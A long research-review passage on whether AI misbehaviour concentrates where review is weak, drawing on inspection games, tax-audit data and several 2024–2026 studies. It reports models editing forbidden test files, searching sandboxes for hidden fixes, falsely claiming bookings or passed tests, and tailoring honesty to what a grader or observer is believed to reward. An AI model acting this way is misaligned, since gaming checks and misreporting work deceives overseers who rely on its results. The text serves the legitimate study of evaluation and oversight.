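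A team can still estimate error for whole groups of cases by planting known examples of misbehavior and counting how many its evaluators miss. The Claude monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested missed far more cheating in large software projects than in short puzzles, so a team using them could give large projects extra review even when the monitors' judgments were confident. But this method only measures errors on the kinds of misbehavior that someone thought to plant, and it doesn't show which confident judgments within a group are wrong.

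Some errors are not explained by the difficulty of the case. In *Error-prone states in visual search*, Wolfe and Choi (2025) note that people looking for a letter T among Ls miss 5% to 10% of the targets, although each is clearly visible. Missing a T once tends not to change the chance of missing it again in the same picture. The same person will probably find the T on the next attempt, so it would be odd to call the picture hard. *Errors in visual search* found that misses are more systematic when the targets are difficult to see, so some pictures can reasonably be called hard.

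This difference affects which remedy will work. If a reviewer misses a visible problem 10% of the time, purely by chance, two separate readings will both miss it only 1% of the time. But a second reading may not help when the deception is successful. Another accountant could have read the same Wirecard screenshots and reached the same conclusion, because neither would have had evidence from the bank.

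### Whether complex misdeeds leave more traces

One argument against expecting grave acts to look easy is that a complicated misdeed usually takes many steps, and each step is a chance for someone to notice. If each of *n* steps has an independent chance *p* of attracting attention, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 40% for a plan of 10 steps and 92% for a plan of 50. If the most ambitious forms of misbehavior need long plans, they may be among the easier ones to detect.

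This is a reason for some optimism about elaborate schemes, but not about an agent that can do serious damage in one command. It also depends on individual steps looking suspicious. If every step resembles normal work and the chance *p* that it attracts attention is only 0.5%, a 50-step plan attracts attention 22% of the time. The chances may also not be independent, since an evaluator who has accepted a false explanation for one step is likely to accept it for the next.

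Someone also has to follow up on what they notice. The Irish Times (2023) reported from documents and court testimony that poor coordination between people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich nearly exposed the truth about Wirecard's trustee accounts in March 2016, more than four years before the company collapsed. The scheme needed several people to give consistent accounts, but there was a visible inconsistency, and Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain a statement by the trustee. The trustee then told EY that he did hold the cash, which removed the doubt, and EY still did not ask the bank.

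## The view that misbehavior goes where review is weak

Wirecard's trustee responded to the auditors' doubts by reassuring them. If AI systems also respond to the people who check them, the most harmful misbehavior may not stay in one kind of case. If reviewers shifted their attention to the hard cases, misbehavior would become more attractive in the easy ones and would move there.

### The inspection game

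Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War, using models called inspection games. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analyzed an arms control treaty that allowed only a few inspections over many periods. The inspected country could choose when to break the treaty, so a predictable inspector would catch nothing. In 1966 Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can gain by announcing a random inspection plan and sticking to it.

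In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a firm that sets its output before its rival responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender also moves first by committing to a random pattern of patrols, and an attacker observes the pattern and picks the best target. In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on such a game to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols.

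Suppose a reviewer divides one unit of review between an easy case and a hard one. A full unit catches a misdeed with probability 0.9 in the easy case and 0.3 in the hard one, and half a unit halves each probability. An uncaught misdeed does harm of 1 in either case. The offender knows the split and picks the case with the greater expected harm.

If the reviewer spends a share *x* on the easy case and the rest on the hard case, the expected harm of a misdeed is 1 − 0.9*x* in the easy case and 1 − 0.3(1 − *x*) in the hard case. The reviewer minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, which means spending 0.25 on the easy case and 0.75 on the hard case. The expected harm is then 0.775 in both cases. The offender does equally well in either, so the game gives no reason to expect misbehavior to cluster in the hard case.

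An offender who is indifferent between the easy and hard cases may still not spread misdeeds evenly across them. Suppose the reviewer keeps moving to wherever review would catch the most, instead of committing to a split. The only stable pattern then has three quarters of the misdeeds in the hard case. Review works three times as well in the easy case, so if more than a quarter of the misdeeds were there, the reviewer would shift toward it and the offender would move to the hard case.

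The result also changes if one case is more harmful than the other.

| Harm in the easy case | Harm in the hard case | Best share of review for the hard case | Expected harm, easy case | Expected harm, hard case | Offender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.775 | 0.775 | Either |
| 1 | 1.2 | 87% | 0.886 | 0.886 | Either |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 1 | 1.4 | Hard |
| 12 | 1 | 0% | 1.2 | 1 | Easy |

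In the third row, the reviewer puts all their effort into the hard case, but a misdeed there still has an expected harm of 1.4, against 1 in the unreviewed easy case. No split of effort can make the offender switch to the easy case. In general, misdeeds stay clustered in the hard case when its harm multiplied by its miss rate under full review is greater than the harm in the easy case. With a miss rate of 0.7, the hard case only has to be more than about 1.43 times as harmful. Full review of the easy case misses only a tenth of misdeeds, so the easy case would have to be more than ten times as harmful as the hard one to attract the offender under every split.

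Extra review can give an offender more reason to choose the hard case. If harm is 1 in both cases and the reviewer can review both fully, the expected harm is 0.1 in the easy case and 0.7 in the hard one, so the offender always picks the hard one.

The game assumes an offender who wants to do harm, knows how the reviewer divides the work, and can act in either case. An agent that cheats to pass a test probably doesn't want to do harm. It would cheat where it was most likely to succeed, and the damage would depend on the task's purpose. It would still have to be able to tell strong review from weak and change its behavior accordingly.

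### Telling agents that someone will check

The simplest test of this view is to tell an agent that someone will review its work. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks in the style of *ImpossibleBench*. Each task had one test that contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass every test only by editing the test file, which the instructions forbade, or by writing code that broke the specification. In half of the 600 episodes, the prompt said that a human auditor would review every file change.

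Two Claude models never cheated. Across all five models, the notice cut the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, but this result was not statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for most of the reduction. Ozer and Nti later ran two more models, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on the same tasks.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
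| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The notice changed DeepSeek's and Qwen's reasoning more than their behavior. When DeepSeek cheated, the risk of detection came up in its reasoning in 18% of episodes without the notice and 53% with it. For Qwen, the rates were 17% and 62%. In one episode, Qwen responded to the prospect of review by preparing a defense, reasoning that an auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary" before it edited the forbidden test file.

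A clearer instruction reduced cheating far more than the notice did. Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. In the matching episodes without this guidance, five of the models cheated, and those five did so 88% of the time. Much of their cheating therefore seems to come from how they resolved an unclear instruction, and we don't need to assume they were looking for weak review to explain it.

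Notices had a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Ghosh's *Truthgate* (2026). With no notice, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks. It cheated on 8 when the prompt said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 6 when the prompt said either that a person would review the work or "This session is recorded". A plain instruction not to special-case the tests, with no mention of an observer, reduced the number to 1. The four wordings hardly affected Sonnet's success on solvable tasks. It passed 29 of 30 with none of these wordings in the prompt, and 28 or 29 with each of them.

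Since the plain instruction worked best, fear of detection may not explain these results. Mentioning review might just remind the model that its developers don't want it to cheat.

A fall in cheating also doesn't show that an agent would move its cheating elsewhere. Ghosh tested this by telling Sonnet that the session was recorded and giving it a second command-line tool that the prompt falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the recorded tool and 24 in a new run with no notice of recording. It wrote none of the 4 cheats through the supposedly private tool.

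This is evidence against a strong tendency for misbehavior to move to where review is weak. The experiment would very probably have detected a full return to the usual rate of cheating, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting a return half that size. Using the private tool also did little to hide a cheat, because the cheat had to end up in the submitted files to pass the tests, and a reviewer could find it there whichever tool the agent had used.

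The agents also did not behave like the offender in an inspection game when questioned. Sonnet and its sister model Opus never mentioned their cheating during the task. When Ghosh asked for a final report, however, they named the special case in all 55 of the cheats they had committed without a script, so a reviewer could have learned about those cheats by asking.

### What a model believes its grader wants

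A capable model may recognize a notice in a prompt as part of a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by changing models' beliefs before the test. They measured reward-seeking, which is how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader here is a process that scores or monitors the model's output.

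Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary use. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims only to satisfy the grader behaves like one that aims to satisfy the developers. Højmark and colleagues therefore had to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos.

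For some copies, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For others, the documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
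|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a task that tempted models to falsify regulatory reports.

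Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the grader's supposed preferences had more influence as training went on. When the documents instead described opposing preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the balance between the two changed comparatively little. The trend therefore seems specific to graders rather than a general tendency to believe documents about authorities.

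These results suggest a plausible mechanism for the third view. A model like the late version might be honest or dishonest depending on whether it thinks a grader rewards honesty or the appearance of success. It would then be dishonest in hard cases in which a grader can't tell good work from bad, but also in easy cases that nobody grades. Højmark and colleagues argue that developers cannot trust reward-seeking models where oversight is absent or flawed.

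Their experiments do not test this directly, because in the honesty tests the documents always told the model what the grader wanted. A model that follows a grader's preferences also may not look for chances to escape review. The trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 they tested had no safety training.

### Sorting without a plan

Training can fit a model's behavior to what its evaluators approve of, even if the model never reasons about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but a susceptible minority approved when the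 chatbot encouraged them.

The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and to treat the rest appropriately, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It told the two groups apart by their descriptions. In the main version of the experiment, the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions did not imply this.

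Training favors this behavior because it gets the most approval. Suppose that 2 users in 100 reward only encouragement and the other 98 reward only sound advice. A model that encourages everyone pleases 2 users, one that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98, and one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards pleases all 100. Training strengthens whatever response each kind of user approved of, so it can produce the third policy without the model ever planning to exploit anyone.

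This kind of sorting requires a cue that distinguishes the groups. Without one, the model could do no better than give everyone sound advice. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually have no information about the paid annotators who judge their answers, so training on annotators' feedback should favor tricks that work on annotators in general. A notice that a human will review the work, or a tool that the prompt describes as unrecorded, could serve as a cue if past rewards had differed depending on whether it was present.

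The harm in the therapy conversations was easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues note that any outside judge would see that a chatbot should not encourage drug use. The susceptible users, however, were poor evaluators of it. When 2% of users were susceptible, tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model because they lacked the cues that set off the harmful behavior. The harm was therefore concentrated where review was weak, but the cases were hard to evaluate only for the users judging them.

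In another setting, misbehavior shifted directly when review changed. A chatbot tried to book tickets for users, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what the tool had done, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second AI model remove from the training data any conversations it judged harmful. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This behavior seemed harder to detect.

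Filtering reduced harmful behavior in several settings, so it does not always just move the problem. The users were simulated, and the models, which had at most 27 billion parameters, were much weaker than those of 2026. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a model understanding its situation, so a weak model is enough to show that it can work.

### What random tax audits miss

Tax records allow a much larger test, among people, of whether wrongdoing occurs where review is weak. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income goes unreported. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found unreported income equal to about 4% to 5% of true income for most income groups, but less than 1% for the top 0.01% of earners.

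Random audits made the richest Americans look unusually honest, putting the unpaid tax of the top 0.01% at less than 0.05%. But the IRS also audits people it has reason to suspect, and those audits alone found that the group owed at least 1.2% more tax than it had declared. This figure assumes that everyone in the group who wasn't audited had paid in full.

Guyton and colleagues identify two main gaps in the random audits, one of which was foreign bank accounts. A crackdown that began in 2008 led many people to disclose such accounts for the first time. In one sample of these people, 187 had already been randomly audited, and auditors had flagged fewer than five of the 187 for failing to report an account.

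The other gap was income from partnerships and S corporations, businesses whose profits count as their owners' personal income for tax. Auditors who examined an owner seldom examined the business's own tax return. They found only about 5% of this income missing, compared with 37% for people who ran a business in their own name. When the IRS audited a random sample of S corporations directly, it found about 20% of their profits missing.

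Even those direct audits probably missed some evasion at the top. They found that large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1% hid only about 5% of their profits. Yet very rich owners of large S corporations were the most likely to disclose using a scheme in which a business buys "insurance" from an offshore company its owner also controls. The IRS found that most of these arrangements were abusive.

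Guyton and colleagues suggest that hidden evasion is concentrated among high earners because concealment has a fixed cost. If a network of shell companies costs $50,000 a year and saves its owner 1% of income in expected taxes and penalties, it is worth buying only for someone who earns more than $5 million. Frequent audits make the network more attractive if they are of a kind that would miss the income it hides, and the IRS audits high earners more often than most people.

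The inspection game above treats the difficulty of reviewing each case as fixed. If offenders can spend resources to make a case harder to review, those with the most to gain will be the most willing to do so. More harmful cases would then be harder to review because offenders had made them that way.

The hidden accounts were not hard to judge once someone had the right records. During the crackdown, the US government took legal action against foreign banks, which handed over information about their American customers. As with Wirecard, the decisive evidence was at a bank, and ordinary auditors didn't have it.

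The tax data show that evasion was common where auditors rarely looked, but they do not show that it moved there in response to audits. The crackdown on foreign accounts is a natural test of whether it did, because the audit rate for partnerships and S corporations fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019. Guyton and colleagues think evasion through these businesses may have grown substantially, but they lack the data to measure it. Their definition of evasion also includes honest mistakes and some arrangements whose legality is unclear.

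Economists disagree about how much the random audits miss. In the audits, the top 1% of earners account for 11.4% of unreported income. Guyton and colleagues estimate that including foreign accounts and business income raises that share by 9 to 33 percentage points. The range is wide because their estimates depend on assumptions about what nobody observed. For example, their estimates of American wealth in tax havens in 2007 run from $750 billion to $1.5 trillion.

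Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who find less inequality in American incomes than some other economists do, attribute about 18% of unreported income to the top 1%. Guyton and colleagues put the share between 21.9% and 39.4% after adding a standard correction for evasion that individual auditors overlook. They think the lower figure leaves out foreign accounts and business income that the audits could not detect. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, argue that Auten and Splinter's results depend on an assumption about how well audits detect evasion, since two thirds of the unreported income in their estimates does not appear in the random audits.

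Splinter has defended the lower estimates in the wider dispute about inequality. In a reply in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), he wrote that the audit data imply little change in the top 1%'s share of income once unreported income is included. He objected that the method used by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman raises that share. Zucman also co-wrote the study of random audits. More random audits of the same kind could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about income that such audits do not find.

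## Whether agents cheat more on harder tasks

Researchers cannot count cheating that no one detects, but they can partly avoid this problem by planting an opportunity for an AI agent to cheat, since they then know what cheating will look like. Several groups did this in 2026 and compared harder tasks with easier ones. Agents often cheated more on the harder tasks, as Greenblatt's experience suggested, but how easily they could find a shortcut and how often they had already failed also seem to matter.

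### Planted shortcuts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents play text-based games with access to a simulated file system. The researchers planted two shortcuts in it: a file containing the answer, and a bug in the game's source code, which the agent could read. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, the bug filled out a short guess with letters from the secret word, so an agent that guessed a single letter learned most of the answer. Software recorded whether the agent opened the answer file or used the bug, so nobody had to interpret its behavior.

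Roth and colleagues made each game harder in five steps.

| Game | What changed | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 |

Five models played each game ten times at each difficulty level. For most combinations of model and game, the cheating rate rose steadily with difficulty. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it was searching the system files because it was unlikely to deduce the word with one guess left.

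Ten games is a small sample. An agent that cheats in three of them could plausibly have a true cheating rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the similar trend across models and games is better evidence than any single rate.

Some of the increase could also be accidental. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models may trigger a bug inadvertently, and longer games give them more chances to do so. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. The planted bug let players put a larger disk on a smaller one. If an agent did this by mistake on 1% of its moves, it would trigger the bug in 7% of the shortest three-disk solutions and 72% of the shortest seven-disk ones. But game length cannot explain the trend in Wordle, where harder games allow fewer guesses. Several models also wrote in their reasoning that they planned to exploit the bugs.

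Agents also cheated less as cheating became harder. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues tested six levels of difficulty, from telling the agent where the answer file was to encrypting it and burying it among decoys. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always cheated when told the location and never when they would have had to look for it. Agents may therefore cheat little on a hard task if it has no easy shortcut.

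If most of an agent's tasks are easy, most of its cheating may be on easy tasks, even if it cheats at a higher rate on hard ones.

### Tasks with no honest solution

AI companies also test models on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, similar to those in *ImpossibleBench*. The table shows how often three Anthropic models tried to cheat on such coding tasks, with and without a prompt telling them not to. The technology site All Things How reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.7, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives those for Claude Mythos Preview.

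| Model | Cheated with no warning | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with Anthropic having made 40 attempts in each condition. If so, Mythos Preview cheated three fewer times than Opus 4.7 in the condition without a warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

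Warnings do not always reduce cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Mythos Preview's cheating rate fell from 13.3% without the warning to 3.8% with it, but Opus 4.6's was higher with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24%).

OpenAI published a different measure for GPT-5.5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model an impossible programming task and counted how often it lied about having completed it. GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. It did not act deceptively on any of Apollo's other tests of covert behavior. The 29% is not comparable with the 45% for Opus 4.7, because an agent can cheat and admit it, or fail without cheating and then falsely claim success.

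OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. It then built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible, informed by the break-in at Hugging Face described later. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

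A rate of zero on this test is an improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason it gives is evaluation awareness, when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

These tests show how often models misbehave when it is impossible or nearly impossible to succeed honestly. They don't include easy versions of the same tasks, so they can't show whether models misbehave more often as tasks get harder.

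### When the impossible task attracts the least cheating

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found that agents cheated least often on the impossible task. They gave seven AI agents tables of invented data and asked them to write programs that predict one column from the others. The agents could see their score on a public test set, and the researchers scored each program on a hidden one.

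In the first task, each row came from a source, such as a device or a user, and included 50 measurements and the source's name. The value to predict was

*y* = (a weighted sum of the measurements) + (a fixed offset for the source) + noise.

The measurements accounted for about 40% of the variation in *y*, the offset for another 40% and noise for the rest. The measurements could not be used to predict the offset. But every source in the public test also appeared in the training data, so an agent could estimate the offset from that source's past values. This greatly improved the public score but not the hidden test score, because the hidden test used new sources.

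The second task had no source names, but each row in the public test had near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third task, the answers were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably do better than 50%. Two AI judges then decided whether each submitted solution was reward hacking.

| Task | Rate of reward hacking | How often the two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources in training and test data | 82.5% | 96.7% |
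| Near-copies in training and test data | 72.5% | 97.6% |
| Coin flips | 16.3% | 86.4% |

Across all three tasks, the judges classified 57% of runs as reward hacking. A rule against relying on such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60% to 54%, a much smaller effect than the audit notices had on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Ghosh's experiment.

The 16.3% reward hacking rate that Prasad and colleagues report for coin flips understates how often agents broke the rules on this impossible task. Agents often read the answers in the public test and used them to choose between programs, which the instructions forbade. The rate is low partly because the judges did not count this as reward hacking if the submitted program did not contain the leaked answers and scored near chance on the hidden test.

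The amount of data is a better measure of difficulty within a task. The first two tasks contained 20,000 distinct sources or groups of near-copies with 100,000 rows, but only 20 with 100 rows, far too few to estimate the weights of 50 measurements reliably. Across all three tasks, reward hacking fell from 71% with 100 rows to 53% with 10,000 and 48% with 100,000. This is consistent with agents cheating less when honest work becomes easier.

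But reward hacking did not fall this way on the task with named sources. Prasad and colleagues suggest that agents kept using the shortcut because it was still the easiest way to get a high score. The names also made this shortcut easy to see in a dataset of any size, whereas near-copies may be harder to notice among 100,000 rows than among 100. The overall rate could therefore have fallen partly because cheating became harder, as in the Wordle experiment with hidden files.

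### Searching for the answer

The games and tables were artificial, but *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) used 20 real programming problems from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Agents had to work out a fix by reading the code, which they could not change. Gui removed all later versions of the code and blocked internet access so that the agents could not find the real fix, then counted their attempts to find it. Eight models tried each task three times.

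Nearly every model searched for the answer on some tasks. They typically began with honest work and started searching when it stalled. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and rewind it to an earlier date, so the copy might still contain the fix. It looked for deleted versions, tried the network and then searched the disk.

Gui reports that the searches were concentrated on the hardest problems. Seven of the eight models searched on a task with a difficulty score of 1.025, two searched on a task with a score of 0.698, and none searched on a task with a score of 0.642, which only required correcting an email address in a copyright notice. Gui did not test the trend statistically.

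The difficulty score is also unusual, because it is the standard deviation of an agent's reward over repeated attempts. For a task that an agent passes with probability *p* and otherwise fails, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is highest when the agent passes half the time, and it is the same for a task passed 10% of the time as for one passed 90% of the time. An impossible task would score zero. Gui's results therefore suggest that agents search most on tasks they sometimes pass and sometimes fail, which are not quite the same as the hardest tasks.

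Some of the behavior Gui counted may be innocent. For example, the most severe category includes listing the system's installed libraries, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. Gui accepts that explanation for one task, which asked the agent to repair the build system.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, did not try to cheat on any of the other 19 tasks, so hard tasks do not make every model cheat. Gui thinks the other models learned to search for answers during training, in environments where the answers were not hidden. This is plausible, since such searches would have earned rewards, but Gui did not train any models to test it.

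### Repeated failure

If agents search for shortcuts when honest work stalls, the cause might be the experience of failing rather than the task's difficulty. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) tested this by changing a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

They first had the model Qwen3.6-27B write short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. In some stories the task went well and in others it went badly, but none involved cheating. They averaged the model's activations for each kind of story and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction they call "task badness".

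To check what task badness measured, the researchers told the model that its fix had failed a test for the *N*th time and that the test had taken *M* seconds. Task badness rose with *N*, leveling off at around ten failures, but did not rise with *M*.

They then ran the model on a task from *ImpossibleBench* on which it normally cheated 97% of the time, and subtracted the task badness direction from its activations while it worked. For comparison, they repeated this with other directions at the same strength.

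| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia, an unrelated emotion | 83% |
| The task is impossible | 80% |
| The task is hard but making progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| The task is going badly | 39% |

The two directions related to difficulty reduced cheating only slightly more than nostalgia did. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted task badness, the model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but it spent longer trying honest fixes. On a second task, adding task badness raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%.

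Subtracting twice as much task badness eliminated cheating on the first task, but in 13 of 20 runs this was because the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed when the output showed it had failed. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would think the model had become safer.

Task badness also rose without intervention over the ten turns before Qwen first edited a test, and fell afterwards. But no level made cheating inevitable, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs began to cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore recommend that monitors track changes within a run.

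The evidence for a general mechanism is limited. The comparison in the table comes from one task and one model, and the changes to the activations were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat. Subtracting task badness also reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, but in GPT-OSS, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Subtracting it made no difference to Gemma on a business task where the instructions didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's work was allowed.

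This account could help explain some of the other results. Roth and colleagues found that threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect on cheating, and Claude and Gemini cheated less when threatened. But a threat at the start of a task is different from a series of failures. The agents predicting coin flips received a score after each attempt rather than a message that they had failed, which may have put less pressure on them than a failing test would. Neither experiment measured task badness, so this remains a guess.

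If the account is right, a reviewer looking for cheating should pay attention to long runs with many failed attempts, even when the task seems easy.

### Whether failures become less consistent

Not every failure on a hard task is purposeful. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. To measure this, they ran models on the same task many times and split the error into two parts. *Bias* is the error that remains in the average result, and *variance* is how much individual results scatter around that average. For a numerical answer,

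average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first makes the same mistake every time. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

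They found that incoherence increased the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size was mixed. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

One objection to this conclusion is that incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even if consistent errors get worse. For example, if squared bias grows from 4 to 9 while variance grows from 1 to 9, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. Another objection is that longer reasoning may be a sign of a harder question rather than the cause of the inconsistency.

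An agent's results can also vary when its behavior is purposeful. An agent that cheats in half of its runs will produce very different outcomes between runs, but each cheat may be a deliberate attempt to raise its score. Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes cheated and sometimes didn't on tasks with the same structure. In most of the runs that both judges called reward hacking, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid.

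When an agent cheats on only some attempts at a task, a small sample is less reliable for a team deciding what to review. If the agent cheats in 30% of attempts, three independent attempts will all be honest 34% of the time.

### Hard to do but easy to check

These experiments mostly vary how hard a task is for the agent. To settle whether the most dangerous cases are the hardest to judge, researchers would also need to vary how hard the result is to evaluate. Instead, they mostly made cheating easy to detect. Roth and colleagues planted shortcuts so that software could detect their use, and cheating on impossible tasks is just as easy to verify.

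*BAITBENCH* comes closest to varying both. Its judges disagreed most about the coin-flip task, which had the lowest rate of reward hacking. Part of that disagreement was about how far above chance a score had to be to count as reward hacking. In all 41 coin-flip cases that both judges called reward hacking, they relied on the record of how the agent had worked, because the submitted code did not directly show the exploit.

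Little was at stake in most of these tasks. Cheating at Wordle, for example, harms nobody. Researchers did not compare harmless tasks with dangerous ones of equal difficulty, so it is unclear whether agents would cheat less when they can see that someone would get hurt.

Cheating on a harmless task can still matter if people rely on the score. The Decoder reports that the evaluation organization METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other publicly available model it had tested. METR wanted to estimate the longest task the model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these figures a reliable measure of the model's capability.

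Some cheating may also have gone uncounted, because Roth and colleagues' software would have recorded a game as honest if the agent had used a shortcut they hadn't planted.

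## Whether errors move to what the evaluator cannot check

Other researchers have designed experiments in which the evaluator has less information than the system it judges, but the researchers know the correct answers. They can therefore count the system's mistakes and see which ones the evaluator misses.

### A weak supervisor and a stronger student

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had small language models supervise larger ones. The small model first learned from human labels to pick the more harmless of two replies to a user. It then labeled about 4,000 new pairs, and the larger model trained on those labels, including the wrong ones.

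Yang and colleagues repeated the training with a competing goal. In one version, the larger model also learned from examples of helpful replies, and helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness. In another, an extra reward pushed the model further toward the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. They then checked which cases the model got wrong because of the competing goal.

They counted a model as able to answer a case correctly if, after training on human labels, it gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75. This divides the cases into four regions.

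| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Student knows** | Both can judge the case | Only the student can judge the case |
| **Student does not know** | Only the supervisor can judge the case | Neither can judge the case |

Yang and colleagues worry most about cases that only the student knows, because the student could get them right and the supervisor would not notice if it didn't. Their *deception score* is the fraction of new errors that fall in this region:

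deception score = |*E* ∩ *R*| / |*E*|.

Here *R* is the set of cases only the student knows. *E* is the set of cases the student got right when it learned from the supervisor alone, but wrong when it also had the rival goal. If the rival goal causes 100 new errors and 30 of them are in *R*, the score is 0.3.

In the first set of experiments, all scores were around or above 0.2. Some were above 0.5, especially when the supervisor was GPT-2-Base, the weakest model. Scores rose with stronger students and fell with stronger supervisors. Moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85 did not change this pattern.

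The threshold counts a case as unknown to the supervisor both when the supervisor is unsure, such as when it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and when it is confidently wrong, such as when it gives that answer 0.1. The score therefore combines evaluator doubt with evaluator error, and a team that reviewed only the supervisor's unsure labels would miss the cases where it was confidently wrong.

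A high score also does not show that errors are concentrated in the region, because the region might be large. A score of 0.5 means that new errors are four times as common in the region as elsewhere if it contains 20% of the cases, but equally common in both if it contains half.

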